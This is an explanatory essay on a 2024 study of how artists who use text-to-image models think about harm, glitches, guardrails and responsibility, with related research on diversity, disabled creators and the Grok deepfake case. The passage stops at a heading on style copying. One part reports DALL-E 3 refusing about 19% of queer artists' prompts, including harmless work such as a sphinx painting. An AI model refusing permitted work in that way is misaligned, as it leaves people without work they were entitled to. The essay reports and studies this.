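# How artists who use image generators think about harm: the 2024 study by Renee Shelby, Shalaleh Rismani and Negar Rostamzadeh

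## What the study asked and how it was done

Text-to-image models are AI models that produce a picture from a written description. In late 2022, Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh held workshops with 15 artists who used such models in their work. They found that the artists thought the models themselves could be harmed, by engineers who removed errors and by companies that restricted what the models could produce. *Generative AI in Creative Practice* also covers the artists' beliefs about using the models, about harm to people and about ways to reduce that harm. The researchers presented the paper in May 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

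Renee Shelby and Negar Rostamzadeh worked at Google Research, and Shalaleh Rismani at McGill University in Montréal. They asked three questions. How do artists use image generators in their work, and what do they count as creativity when they do? What harms do artists see, and what drives those harms? What do artists think of efforts to reduce those harms?

All three researchers had already helped write a taxonomy of sociotechnical harms, which are harms people experience when a system's technology and its social setting interact. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five types. Representational harm reproduces unjust hierarchies among social groups, as when a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. Allocative harm withholds opportunities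 or resources, for example when advertisers target housing ads by race. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. The review cites speech recognition with a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Interpersonal harm damages relations between people and includes stalking, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent. Social system harm occurs on a larger scale, for example through misinformation or environmental damage. The review also lists under this type the harm that text-to-image models may do to creative economies.

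All five types describe harm to people or to the world they live in. The taxonomy defines harm in terms of "lived experiences", which a model does not have, so it has no place for a harmed model. Shelby and colleagues had warned in the same paper that such a list can narrow the imagination of those who use it, and that communities may describe harm in ways that scholars do not, which the artists went on to do.

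The models learn from large collections of pictures with captions. Most of them start from random visual noise and remove it step by step, guided by the written description, until a picture remains. The result may look like a photograph, but no camera recorded it. *Prompting Aesthetic Ideologies of Generative Text-to-Image AI* (2025) compares it to a painting that a computer model paints with pixels. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 brought the technology to a wide public in mid-2022. Companies commonly add guardrails, such as blocklists of forbidden words and safety classifiers, which screen the user's request or the finished picture. Users see very little of what happens between the request and the picture.

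### Folk theories

People form ideas about how a device works even when they cannot see inside it. The anthropologist Willett Kempton called such ideas folk theories, and in 1986 he described two about home thermostats. Some people believed that a higher setting makes the furnace heat faster, much as opening a tap further makes the water run faster. In fact, an ordinary thermostat only switches the furnace on and off. Shelby and colleagues follow Kempton in calling these theories "folk" because a social group shares them and its members acquire them "from everyday experience or social interaction".

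Researchers later applied the idea to social media, where an algorithm that users cannot inspect decides which posts they see. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published a study of folk theories of social feeds in 2016, and Michael Ann DeVito and colleagues published one in 2017 about Twitter users who resisted a change to the algorithm. DeVito uses the term more broadly, to include users' own assessments of a system's risks and benefits.

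The broader definition of "folk theory" matters here because many of the artists' beliefs are about what ought to happen. The belief that artists, developers and moderators should share responsibility for harm is a demand rather than an explanation of how a model works. The belief that true creativity goes beyond what a model does by default is a standard for judging art. Neither would count as a folk theory if the term covered only explanations, as Kempton's thermostat example suggests. Shelby and colleagues are open about this. They write of "beliefs and normative expectations", treat folk theories as arguments about what is wrong and how to put it right, and call the artists' visions of the future "self-interested". The label fits under this broad definition, but the drawback is that it groups preferences with claims that evidence could refute, such as the claim that harm depends on context.

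Other studies of image models have stayed closer to the term's narrow sense. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, use it for the simplified beliefs people rely on when they don't fully understand a system. These beliefs are good enough for basic use but produce brittle expectations. One interviewee understood so few of the terms on the screen that they typed into whichever box looked like a text field. Di Lodovico, Torrielli and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Develop Folk Theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, interviewed 20 people about how they explained Stable Diffusion's outputs. The explanations varied widely, and some appeared peculiar to this technology. Participants reasoned both inductively and deductively, and they ascribed various "mental states" to the model.

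When the artists talked about harming a model, they meant something closer to spoiling a material than to hurting a creature. They compared the models with sculpture and photography, and Shelby and colleagues do not report that any of them thought a model had feelings. The two studies also differed in topic, since the Turin team asked people why a picture came out as it did, while the artists discussed what the models were good for and who might damage them.

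### The workshops

The researchers began recruiting in early October 2022, just after DALL-E 2 opened to everyone in late September. They recruited through Google Arts and Culture, a non-commercial institute that works with artists and cultural organisations around the world, and interested artists passed the invitation on to people they knew. Participants had to be adults who identified as artists, were familiar with text-to-image models and had already used them in their creative work. The researchers set no minimum level of experience because the tools had been widely available for only a short time.

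The researchers contacted 26 candidates and accepted 15, nine men and six women. According to the paper, the artists came from ten countries: five in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Switzerland, Poland and Sweden), two in Africa (Kenya and Zimbabwe), and India, Hong Kong and the United States. The paper calls them "ML-artists", after machine learning. Their work included film, sculpture, performance and interactive installations, and much of it was already about technology's effects on society.

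The event took place online, in English, over two days. On the first day, the artists introduced themselves and heard talks that gave them a common vocabulary. On the second day, they took part in three workshops of 75 to 90 minutes each, with five facilitators. The first workshop opened with a ten-minute talk on how the models are built. The artists then used a shared online whiteboard to write and draw about how they worked, what they valued and where the models fit into their work.

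The second workshop began with a 15-minute talk on sociotechnical harms. The researchers then randomly divided the artists into five small groups, which discussed who or what the use of the models might harm and where the harm came from. In the third workshop, the artists considered which harms were most important to reduce, how to reduce them, and which communities should take part.

From January to May 2023, Shelby and Rismani analysed the recordings, the facilitators' notes and the whiteboards. They used reflexive thematic analysis, a method of finding patterns of meaning in what people say, in which the researchers' interpretation is an acknowledged part of the result. Each first worked alone, attaching short labels, or codes, to passages of interest. Over four rounds of discussion they grouped the codes into themes and resolved their disagreements, and Rostamzadeh then confirmed the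 findings. They had folk theories in mind as a possible frame during this work, and they chose the final wording themselves. The ten statements below are therefore the researchers' summary of two days of discussion, and no artist endorsed the list.

| Subject | Theory |
|---|---|
| Use | The models are an artistic medium with properties of their own |
| Use | They are also a mundane tool for prototypes and for showing ideas to collaborators |
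| Use | They widen access to creative expression and the forms it can take |
| Use | True creativity means rising above what the models do by default |
| Harm | Removing failures, glitches and bugs harms the models as a medium |
| Harm | Limiting what the models can do, and who can have them, harms creative practice |
| Harm | Harms from use depend on context and fall unequally |
| Harm reduction | Openness about the models helps artists create and informs others about suitable uses |
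| Harm reduction | More control for artists over a model's settings protects the medium |
| Harm reduction | Artists, developers and moderators should share responsibility |

According to the paper's abstract, the artists thought that both engineering and company policy harm the models. But in the list itself, only removing errors harms them. Restrictions harm creative practice, a human activity, and the older taxonomy could classify that harm as a loss of agency or control. So the stranger half of the finding, that models are harmed, rests mainly on what the artists thought about errors.

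Shelby and colleagues argue that the beliefs about use shape the other two sets of beliefs. An artist who treats blur and distortion as properties of a material will object when engineers remove them, and will ask for more control over the model. This is plausible, but the study can't establish the direction of influence. Someone might just as well be annoyed by a blocked request first and later arrive at the idea of a medium that needs protection. The order of discussion also favoured the researchers' explanation, because participants spent an hour on what they did with the models and what they valued before they turned to harm.

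### What the design can bear

The most important limitation, which the authors acknowledge, is that all the participants had chosen to use the models and probably viewed them more favourably than other artists did. Some art forums, competitions and conventions had by then banned AI-generated images, but the study does not cover that opposition. It also leaves out artists without access to the models and those who do no digital work. It covers only one community and does not compare it with others. The authors also note that they all work at institutions in the Global North.

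The study recruited artists through a Google partner, which further narrowed the pool to people connected to that partner directly or second-hand. The authors acknowledge this too, but don't discuss how it might have affected what the artists said. Google researchers build image models, so artists speaking to them may soften their criticism or see a chance to ask for better access. Softened criticism seems the weaker concern, since participants did complain about the power of developers, and much of what they proposed would give artists like themselves more control.

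The talk on harm may also have influenced what participants said, since people who have just heard a list of harms are likely to repeat it. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applies methods from safety engineering to image models, appears to describe the same workshops. Its appendix gives the workshop plan, which assigned one of the taxonomy's five types of harm to each of the five groups. If the facilitators followed the plan, the conventional harms in the results came partly from the researchers.

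The harmed model is harder to explain in this way because it was not on the list, but other questions may have encouraged the idea. The plan has the facilitators ask artists which harms the taxonomy had missed, and whether they had ever "leveraged" a model's failures in their work, a wording that suggests failures can be useful. Good interviewers ask such questions, and the answers can still be sincere, but they are less spontaneous than the phrase "folk theory" implies.

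Readers mostly cannot tell how many of the 15 artists held each view. Shelby and colleagues write that "all" or "many" artists agreed on certain points and otherwise tend to say "they". Eleven of the artists appear in numbered quotations. The quotations for the two theories about the harm that repairs and restrictions do come from three people, two from the United Kingdom and one from India. Reflexive thematic analysis does not aim to count views, so it would be unfair to fault the researchers for not doing so. Still, a folk theory is by definition shared by a group, and readers have to take that largely on trust here. In their own research, Liu and colleagues interviewed eight artists and hobbyists, then surveyed 159 more to see whether the same patterns appeared outside the interviews. Nobody has done this for the ten theories in the 2024 paper.

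The reporting is also inconsistent in places. The 2024 paper's account of its analysis mentions "eleven folk theories", but the paper lists and discusses ten; perhaps the authors merged two at a late stage. Rismani and colleagues also report 15 artists, but from six countries instead of ten, and neither paper explains the difference. They state that they invited only people with at least a year of professional work in the arts, which the 2024 paper does not mention. Their appendix puts harm reduction in the second session, while the main text of both papers puts it in the third. These discrepancies don't change what the artists said, but the number of countries affects how much weight to give the words "global" and "cross-cultural", which the 2024 paper uses for its participants.

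## Glitches: why some artists do not want image models perfected

A glitch is an unintended output, such as a blur or a distorted face, that engineers would usually count as an error and try to remove. The artists in the 2024 study wanted to keep such errors. They reasoned from the beliefs that an image model is an artistic medium and that true creativity means going beyond what the medium does by default.

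These artists used "medium" to mean a material that an artist shapes and whose quirks matter to the finished work. They thought that artists must explore any medium to learn its properties, which for image models include the errors. One artist from the United Kingdom, called P5 in the paper, had made a video series about journeys and the impermanence of the world. P5 applied a model to a collection of videos and got blurry, smudged footage. P5 found it truer to physical experience than crisp film, though an engineer would have seen it as a failure to produce high-resolution video.

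This attitude is older than text-to-image models. *Creative ML Assemblages* (Shelby, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) describes a culture in which artists treat algorithms and data as raw material and resist engineering values such as accuracy and productivity.

The workshop artists did not consider typing a request and accepting the result to be true creativity. P6, a documentary filmmaker from Poland, spoke of "imprinting" her own way of seeing on a model so that its pictures would express it. Many wanted to fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller set of chosen examples. P12, from Switzerland, turned generated pictures into newspapers, postcards and interactive objects, because a picture becomes interesting when people see it somewhere unexpected.

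The artists therefore concluded that perfecting a model damages it. P8, an artist from India, feared that limits on the models would turn them from pencils, which can draw anything, into stencils, which can produce only the shapes already cut into them.

The conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems to. P12's postcards would work just as well with flawless pictures, and P6's imprinting depends on being able to train the model, whatever errors it makes. If creativity means going beyond the default, artists can go beyond a polished default too, and polishing does damage only if it also takes away their means of doing so. P8's remark was about limits, so it applies to blocked words at least as well as to repaired errors. Of the artists Shelby and colleagues quote on this theory, only P5 complained directly about polish, calling it a "sterilization" of the technology for commercial needs.

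P5's video series is also an awkward example because P5 made it with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of model introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One generates pictures, and the other learns to tell them apart from real pictures in the training data. A basic GAN takes no written description, so the study's best example of a valuable glitch doesn't come from a text-to-image model. But users of text-to-image models value glitches too. Chang, Druga and colleagues (2023), in *The Prompt Artists*, studied prolific users of these models and found that some turned glitches into artistic styles.

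### Failure as engineers see it

Rismani and colleagues applied two safety engineering methods to image models. Engineers developed both methods to find and prevent failures in products such as aircraft and medical devices.

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts break a process into steps and identify how each could go wrong. They score every possible failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it, then multiply the three scores and prioritize the failures with the highest results. In System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the losses people want to avoid. They map who or what controls each part of a system, then look for control actions that would be dangerous if omitted, done incorrectly or done at the wrong time.

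To analyze how artists use the models, Rismani and colleagues imagined a filmmaker who generates storyboard pictures to show a client. One step in the FMEA is choosing an image, and one possible failure is that the filmmaker finds only a few suitable pictures and is dissatisfied. The possible causes are poor image quality and pictures that do not match the request or fail to inspire. To catch the problem, the researchers suggest user testing and user reports.

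FMEA judges each step by its purpose. The purpose in this scenario is to satisfy a client, so P5's blur would be a defect. In an analysis of P5's video series, sharp footage would be the failure. Rismani and colleagues come close to recognising this when they include loss of creativity among the losses to avoid and accept that a harmful picture may not be a failure if the artist means to provoke. But they make no similar exception for low image quality.

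### Artists who knew the older models

Artists who worked with both generations of models can better judge whether something has been lost. For *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution* (2026), Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues interviewed 30 artists who had made work involving machine learning before 2020. They found 124 candidates through six online galleries and wrote to 70 of them. They held almost all the interviews in late 2024. Two artists were interviewed together, so there were 29 interviews to analyse.

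In 11 of the 29, artists described a shift from glitchy, abstract images to photorealistic and often predictable ones. Six rejected fidelity for its own sake. One compared the change to the move from vinyl records to CDs and missed the softness of the older images. Only three saw an opportunity. One of them said that newer tools for filling in or extending part of a picture make it possible to create coherent frescoes and collages.

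Seven artists also found the newer models harder to alter. Earlier artists had deliberately undertrained their models or interfered with the inner layers to produce distortions. That is difficult when a company runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. One artist explained that you can misuse and hack a model on your own machine. Even when artists can download a large model, training one from scratch costs too much, and some find the newer designs hard to understand.

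The artists gave two main reasons for the narrower range of images. They thought the newer models tie words and pictures together too firmly. Seven found written prompts restrictive, and one complained that the output never breaks completely free of the prompt. They also blamed the mass of AI pictures online, which has made a certain look commonplace. Neither reason involves engineers repairing errors. The newer models are also harder to alter, but that is because of their size and because companies host them, not because of repairs. The artists were describing a move from one kind of model to another, which also gave them fewer chances to put glitches back. The interviews therefore support the workshop artists' sense of loss much better than their explanation for it.

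The interviews may overstate even the sense of loss. Sanchez and colleagues briefed participants on the changes since 2020 before each interview and asked some questions meant to prompt comparisons, which may have encouraged talk of decline. The participants had built their practices around the older tools, and two of them admitted to nostalgia for their early experiments. One recalled that the GAN look had itself become a cliché. But the counts include only those who raised a point, so the remaining 18 interviews are not evidence of disagreement.

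### Measuring variety

Researchers can test the complaint that the pictures have become predictable. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, asked people to look at sets of pictures that a model had made from a single prompt and to name something they wanted to vary, such as the artistic style. The researchers then measured how much four pictures from the same prompt differed in that respect. They used the Vendi score, which works out the effective number of different pictures in a set from how similar each pair is. It runs from 1, when all the pictures are alike, to the size of the set. To get a scale from 0 to 1, they calculated

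variety = (Vendi score − 1) / (number of pictures − 1).

| Model | Variety | Effective number of different pictures, out of four | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.21 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.12 | 1.4 | 0.89 |

The Stable Diffusion models date from 2024 and the other two are newer. The newer models followed the prompt more closely and varied less, which is what the artists complained of. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and FLUX.2 klein is distilled, which makes a model faster but tends to reduce the variety of its pictures. All the scores may also be low because people probably asked to vary whatever the first pictures had in common. However, the newer models also varied less on two other measures that didn't depend on what people had asked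 for.

One likely cause of this loss of variety is close to what the workshop artists suspected. Engineers often fine-tune image models to please people. The model generates pictures, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. If nothing rewards variety, the model can score best by producing the same picture every time. The title of *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) refers to a mathematical function that puts all the probability on a single point, which is where such training tends to lead. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem. So polishing a model can narrow what it produces, but both papers also present training methods that keep more variety without giving up the gains in quality. Preference training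 may not be the only cause, since according to *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) researchers still know little about where and why variety disappears inside the models.

In an earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues collected 24,591 human judgments of five models. Raters compared sets of eight pictures for variety in one named attribute, such as the colour of apples. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not significantly beat any other model, so variety had increased between those generations, at least for everyday objects. The decline that Khanuja and colleagues' figures suggest may have come later, or the two methods may measure different things.

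Albuquerque and colleagues also found that people judge variety poorly when they don't know which attribute to look at. In a pilot with sets of four pictures, raters gave the intended answer 82.5% of the time when they knew the attribute and 30% of the time when they did not. An overall impression that AI pictures have become more alike may therefore be unreliable, even when it comes from an artist.

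None of these studies measures glitches. A model could draw apples in every colour and never produce anything like P5's smudged footage. Variety among well-made pictures is relevant to the complaint that models are predictable, but it can't show whether they still make the strange mistakes some artists want.

Khanuja and colleagues found that image models can still produce much of the variety that plain requests fail to bring out. They trained a language model to turn one prompt into four different ones and left the image model unchanged. With Qwen-Image, variety rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while the match to the original prompt fell by about 3%. This fits the artists' belief about creativity better than their belief about damage, because it suggests that someone who works at it can get much more varied images than the model produces by default. However, rewriting the prompt did not reliably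 change the camera angle or framing.

### Who can still use the errors

One reply to the artists is that a better new model leaves the old ones intact. Six of the artists Sanchez and colleagues interviewed planned to keep using tools they already knew. One was still finding new uses for DeepDream, a 2015 program that makes psychedelic images. Another had worked for years with old algorithms on a graphics card with three gigabytes of memory.

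Artists can also alter newer models if they can download them. For his work *Ghosts*, Terence Broad created a new glitch in Stable Diffusion, a model built for realistic pictures, by fine-tuning it to suppress its ability to generate human bodies. When he then prompted it with only the names of supermodels such as Kate Moss, traces of their likenesses appeared.

The reply works less well for hosted models. A company can replace the model behind its service, and customers without a copy cannot go back to the old version. An older model is not always a substitute, since an artist may want to explore the failures of the systems everyone else uses now. The case for real damage is strongest here, and it depends more on who controls the model than on whether engineers have improved it.

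Many users also need reliable pictures. Shelby and colleagues accept that errors have to be fixed when people use the models for polished commercial work. The artists benefited from reliability too. P6 used image models to make mood boards before she wrote a detailed outline of a film. P8, who feared that the models would become stencils, used Midjourney or DALL-E to show a 3D artist his ideas for a virtual-reality space. Pictures that didn't match his descriptions would have been little help. The need for reliability and the wish to keep glitches conflict only if everyone has to use the same version of a model with the same settings.

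## Guardrails: who should decide what a model may draw

Companies build guardrails to keep a model from producing pictures they consider harmful. The artists in the 2024 study thought these limits harmed creative practice. Their three proposals for reducing harm are largely about who should set the limits and who should be held responsible for the results.

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which Shelby co-wrote, distinguishes three kinds of guardrails. Developers can remove unwanted pictures from the training data, so that the model hardly learns to draw such things. They can change the model, for example by training it further on human feedback. Or they can filter the requests and the finished pictures. Filters are the quickest to adjust because nobody has to retrain the model.

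Hao and colleagues define a model's safety as the share of its pictures that are harmless:

safe rate = 1 − (harmful pictures / all pictures generated).

This formula does not account for purpose. A realistic picture of a massacre lowers the score whether its maker wanted to protest the killing or enjoy it. The paper partly makes up for this by advising developers to choose their definitions of harm, and the strictness of their filters, according to who will use the model and for what.

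To show how a developer might set a filter, the researchers gave a model 10,226 prompts, about half of them written to provoke harmful pictures, and generated 40,904 pictures. A separate classifier scored each picture for sexual content. The researchers then tested a rule that would block the pictures with the top 5% of scores. The rule doesn't depend on gender, but when prompts left gender open, it would have blocked 4.8% of pictures of feminine-presenting people and 3.1% of pictures of masculine-presenting people. When prompts specified gender, the rates were almost equal, at 3.6% and 3.7%. For matched pairs such as "a female doctor" and "a male doctor", the gap reversed, at 1.2% and 2.4%. The same filter can therefore look fair or unfair depending on which prompts the developer tests.

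### Art that shows what is wrong

The artists argued that critical art has long depicted social harms in order to change them, and that a model unable to depict those harms is useless for such art. Shelby and colleagues quote only two artists for this argument, both from the United Kingdom. P5 said that much art holds up a mirror to society, and P7 wanted to protect artists' ability to make worlds that "fit uncomfortably" with people's definitions of right and wrong. P10, from Zimbabwe, gives a more concrete example elsewhere in the paper. He was working on a project about how the media portray certain groups and how those portrayals feed the biases of image models, and he would have less to show if a company filtered out the biased pictures.

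The artists wanted different degrees of freedom. Many accepted that developers limit the models because the general public uses them. P7 wanted to be able to turn every restriction off. P2, from France, wanted finer control over pictures but "within guardrails", and named spiders and pornography as things to keep out.

A settings menu could satisfy both P2 and P7, since each could choose what to see. But it would only help users avoid pictures that might upset them, and would do nothing for other people shown in a picture.

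A menu also cannot make a model draw what it never learned to draw. Hao and colleagues had removed from their training data the violent and sexually explicit pictures their software could detect. Even prompts meant to produce violence mostly led to pictures with low violence scores. When prompts named or described hate symbols, such as the swastika, the detector found none in the resulting pictures. Switching off a filter would not help an artist who wanted that model to draw a swastika for an anti-fascist poster.

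### What a cautious model leaves out

A later study of people whose subjects often set off the filters supports the artists' objection. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to the image model DALL-E 3 and the language model GPT-4. They held ten online workshops over five weeks, logged the artists' prompts and asked them to make slides about their experiences.

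Participants met refusals when their work involved bodies, sex or politics. One tried to generate a female sphinx in the style of the symbolist painter Gustave Moreau and blamed her failure on checks for bare breasts. Another asked GPT-4 for homoerotic poetry and thought it sounded like "the most closeted poet I've ever read". A third struggled to make pictures critical of the police, such as scenes of arrests at protests. The workshop artists had similar critical art in mind. Some participants suspected that the companies had designed the models for office use, and one asked who defines what is "Safe For Work".

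DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the group's 2,092 attempts, or about 19%. Taylor and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each word in a prompt was associated with rejection. "Erotic", "police" and "female" were among the 40 words most strongly linked to rejection, while "male" was among the 40 most strongly linked to acceptance. We can't infer from the 19% how often ordinary users are refused, because most participants seemed keener to test or break the models than to make art with them. The association with "female" may partly reflect what else those prompts contained. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared prompts that left gender open, but not in their other two comparisons.

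Some of the artists' frustrations did not involve refusals. DALL-E 3 added butterflies to a picture of a tornado, which the artist took as an insistence on hope. Another participant entered the single word "intimacy" 24 times. The system refused five times, and none of the pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. GPT-4 likewise made critical letters warmer than their writers wanted. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such tendencies may come from the training data or from human feedback during training, so loosening the filters would not remove them.

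The study shows that a cautious system can get in the way of harmless work. It has no comparison group of other artists, and because it tested models OpenAI has since replaced, it can't show how strict current systems are. Taylor and colleagues propose letting users opt in to lighter moderation, as some search engines and social media sites do. They would aim restrictions at harms such as intimate pictures of people who have not consented, and they point out that a poem about gay sex harms nobody in itself.

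### Pictures of people who never agreed

The case for guardrails is clearest when a picture shows a real person. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Some users had it undress children in photographs and put them in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

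Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened an investigation into Grok deepfakes in January 2026. He examined whether the companies had "valid consent" to use people's personal information to make the pictures (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation*, 2026). In June he concluded that the pictures had violated Canadian privacy law (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026).

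Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. Within three days, according to Ofcom (2026), X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties concerning illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) records no finding of a breach so far. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission is also investigating, and Vergnolle notes that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. She asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

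The Grok case is a strong argument against giving every user the switch that P7 wanted. The people in the photographs had no say in the settings, and a user who means to humiliate someone will choose the loosest ones. But the case does little to justify refusing to draw a sphinx. A rule against sexual pictures of real people without their consent would have covered the abuse on X and still allowed most of what Taylor and colleagues' participants wanted to make.

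Such a rule is hard to enforce because a filter can examine a photograph but can't tell whether the person in it consented. A company that wants to be safe may refuse all nudity based on photographs, which would also block an artist's nude self-portrait. The rule is even harder to apply to satire. Taylor and colleagues mention *The Rupublicans Project*, in which a married couple used AI to picture anti-LGBTQ+ politicians in drag and raised money for queer causes. The politicians presumably did not consent. A ban on sexual images might still allow the project, depending on how a company classifies drag, but a ban on any unapproved picture of a real person would block it.

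### Three remedies

The workshop artists' first proposal was transparency. P15, from the United Kingdom, wanted to see "what is intentionally left out" of a model, and P9, from the United States, asked how a model could show users its cultural gaps. Developers would have to publish what they trained a model on, what they removed and what the model does badly. Artists could then choose a suitable model, and other users could learn when not to rely on one.

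P11, from Kenya, looked through LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned pictures that developers have used to train image models, and found problems with how it labelled the Maasai people of East Africa. Shelby and colleagues use this example to show that developers are responsible for careless labelling. But P11 could find the problems only because the collection was open to inspection. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Artists can learn from a summary where the pictures came from, but P11 would not have found the faulty labels in one.

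This kind of openness could reduce representational harm, as long as someone corrects the errors it exposes. It would have done little for the people in the Grok pictures, because the users who made those pictures knew what they were doing.

The artists also wanted more control over the models. P5 wanted working with one to feel like shaping a material. One discussion group imagined artists training models on their own pictures, with the developer's system serving only as "a recipe". For this, artists would need adjustable filters, the means to fine-tune a model, and a way to restore any material that developers had removed from the training data. This much control would reduce the harm to creative practice, and it could help with the cheerful, conventional pictures that adjusting filters doesn't change.

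It would also make abuse easier. The artists had heard of one case from P2, who told the group about someone who had fine-tuned a model to make pictures of a fellow artist. A company could lower the risk by offering the looser settings only to artists it had vetted, but it would then decide who counts as an artist, and the workshop participants already thought developers had too much power.

Their last proposal was to share responsibility among artists, developers and moderators. P7 objected that, unlike in other artistic media, the people who create the models also moderate them. P8, from India, did not want any one organisation to impose a "morally correct system", and accepted that artists who gain more control should bear more responsibility. P15 wanted non-commercial developers to survive alongside companies. The proposal would require moderators who are independent of the developer,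 and some agreement about who is responsible for which harm.

The events on X fit P7's complaint well. Musk's companies made the chatbot, ran the network where the pictures spread and set the rules for both. Regulators can act as an outside check, but they are slow. X announced its new measures within days of Ofcom opening its case, and nine months later Ofcom was still gathering evidence. Independent moderation would reduce interpersonal harm only if the moderators could act before a picture spreads.

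Artists also disagree about who is responsible. When Sanchez and colleagues interviewed artists who had worked with machine learning since before 2020, artists in four of the 29 interviews considered large models unavoidably unethical. They mostly blamed the organisations that build the models, arguing that nobody can gather so much data without exploiting the people who made it. One wondered whether using a "tainted" model for a small part of the process also taints the work. In three interviews, artists put the responsibility on users. One of them was "very strictly against" attempts to force values onto the training data. Three more put creative freedom ahead of ethical concerns, and one would happily have trained a model on all the music in the world.

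These artists talked mainly about how companies build models and less about what a finished model should refuse, but their answers still lead to different rules. Someone who blames the builders will want limits on training, while someone who blames the users will want an unrestricted model and penalties for misuse. Both can accept "shared responsibility" only while it leaves each party's duties unspecified.

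### How Shelby and colleagues read the demands

Shelby and colleagues report the artists' theories with some detachment. They borrow the term "ontological gerrymandering" from the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch, who used it for the way people describing a social problem draw a boundary between what they question and what they leave unchallenged. The artists took it for granted that a model is a medium, which let them describe repairs and restrictions as damage. Someone who assumes that a model is a consumer product will see the same restrictions as ordinary safety features.

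Shelby and colleagues call the artists' visions self-interested. They also concede that full control over a model may be infeasible for social, ethical and regulatory reasons, and that other communities, including artists who don't use machine learning, may want something different. They still think that spreading decisions more widely could lead to fairer systems. They use the artists as their example of gerrymandering, but companies draw such boundaries too. A company can present its guardrails as protection for the public and leave out that they also protect its reputation, which is roughly what Taylor and colleagues' participants suspected.

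The paper ends its discussion with four recommendations for researchers and for people who work on responsible AI:

1. Use folk theories to study how a community sees a technology's problems and their solutions.
2. Consider how the theories of different communities differ.
3. Examine beliefs about use, harm and harm reduction together.
4. Read these beliefs against policy and regulation, with equitable outcomes as the goal.

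These recommendations are about research and don't specify which limits a company should lift. For guardrails, the comparison between communities matters most. The workshops brought together people who make pictures with the models, but a decision about what a model may draw also affects people who appear in the pictures and have never used one.

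## Style copying, bias and lost work: harms that depend on context

People who never use an image model can still lose work to one, or find their style or face in its pictures. The artists in the 2024 study recognised these harms but thought the harms depended on the industry, the purpose of a picture and who sees it. This view fits their beliefs that an image model is an everyday tool for trying out ideas and explaining them to collaborators, and that it gives more people access to art.

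When artists use a model as an everyday tool, its pictures don't appear in the finished work. The mood boards of P6, the Polish filmmaker, and the sketches P8 made for a 3D artist reached a few people who knew what the pictures were. P6 also valued the models for depicting memories and wishes for which there is no footage. Such a picture deceives nobody on a mood board, but viewers of a documentary could mistake it for a record of a real event. Shelby and colleagues report that using a picture in a prototype raises different questions about authenticity from using it as the final piece.

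All the artists were excited about wider access. P9, from the United States, thought the models would help people who aren't comfortable with other ways of making pictures, and saw this as a matter of free expression. P10, who taught himself, thought the models could make up for gaps in higher education and let people into industries that had been closed to them. But what helps newcomers may harm people already working in those industries. P10 said that something harmful in one way "results in an upside somewhere else".

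Calling a harm "contextual" can therefore mean two things. Context may determine whether a picture does any harm at all, as with P6's mood board, or only who suffers and who benefits. In the second case, the harm is real even if somebody else gains.

### Who gains access

*Painting with Cameras and Drawing with Text*, a 2024 study by Bennett, Shelby and colleagues, gives some evidence about access. They interviewed ten disabled creators in the United States, eight of whom used AI in or around their work.

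Danielle Montour, who is blind, asked two chatbots for a picture of a dog made of geometric shapes, with its parts in different colours. Her embosser turns colour intensity into the height of raised dots, so she could feel the drawing and decide what to change. Jules Dameron, a Deaf director whose first language is American Sign Language, used ChatGPT to write in English and finds it unfair that people scrutinise Deaf people's English. M Eilo trained models on computer-generated data because collecting photographs in many places was not physically feasible.

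These are real gains, but few of them came from text-to-image models. Montour and Dameron used language models. Jennifer Justice used Midjourney to get reference pictures for her surrealist paintings, but she had been to art school and already knew how to paint. The interviews give more support to the general claim that AI can remove barriers than to P10's claim that image models can bring newcomers into creative industries. Some barriers have little to do with technology. Montour didn't know she could draw until she was 19, when an art teacher insisted that she could. At school, people had always sent her to the pottery wheel.

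### Copying a style or a face

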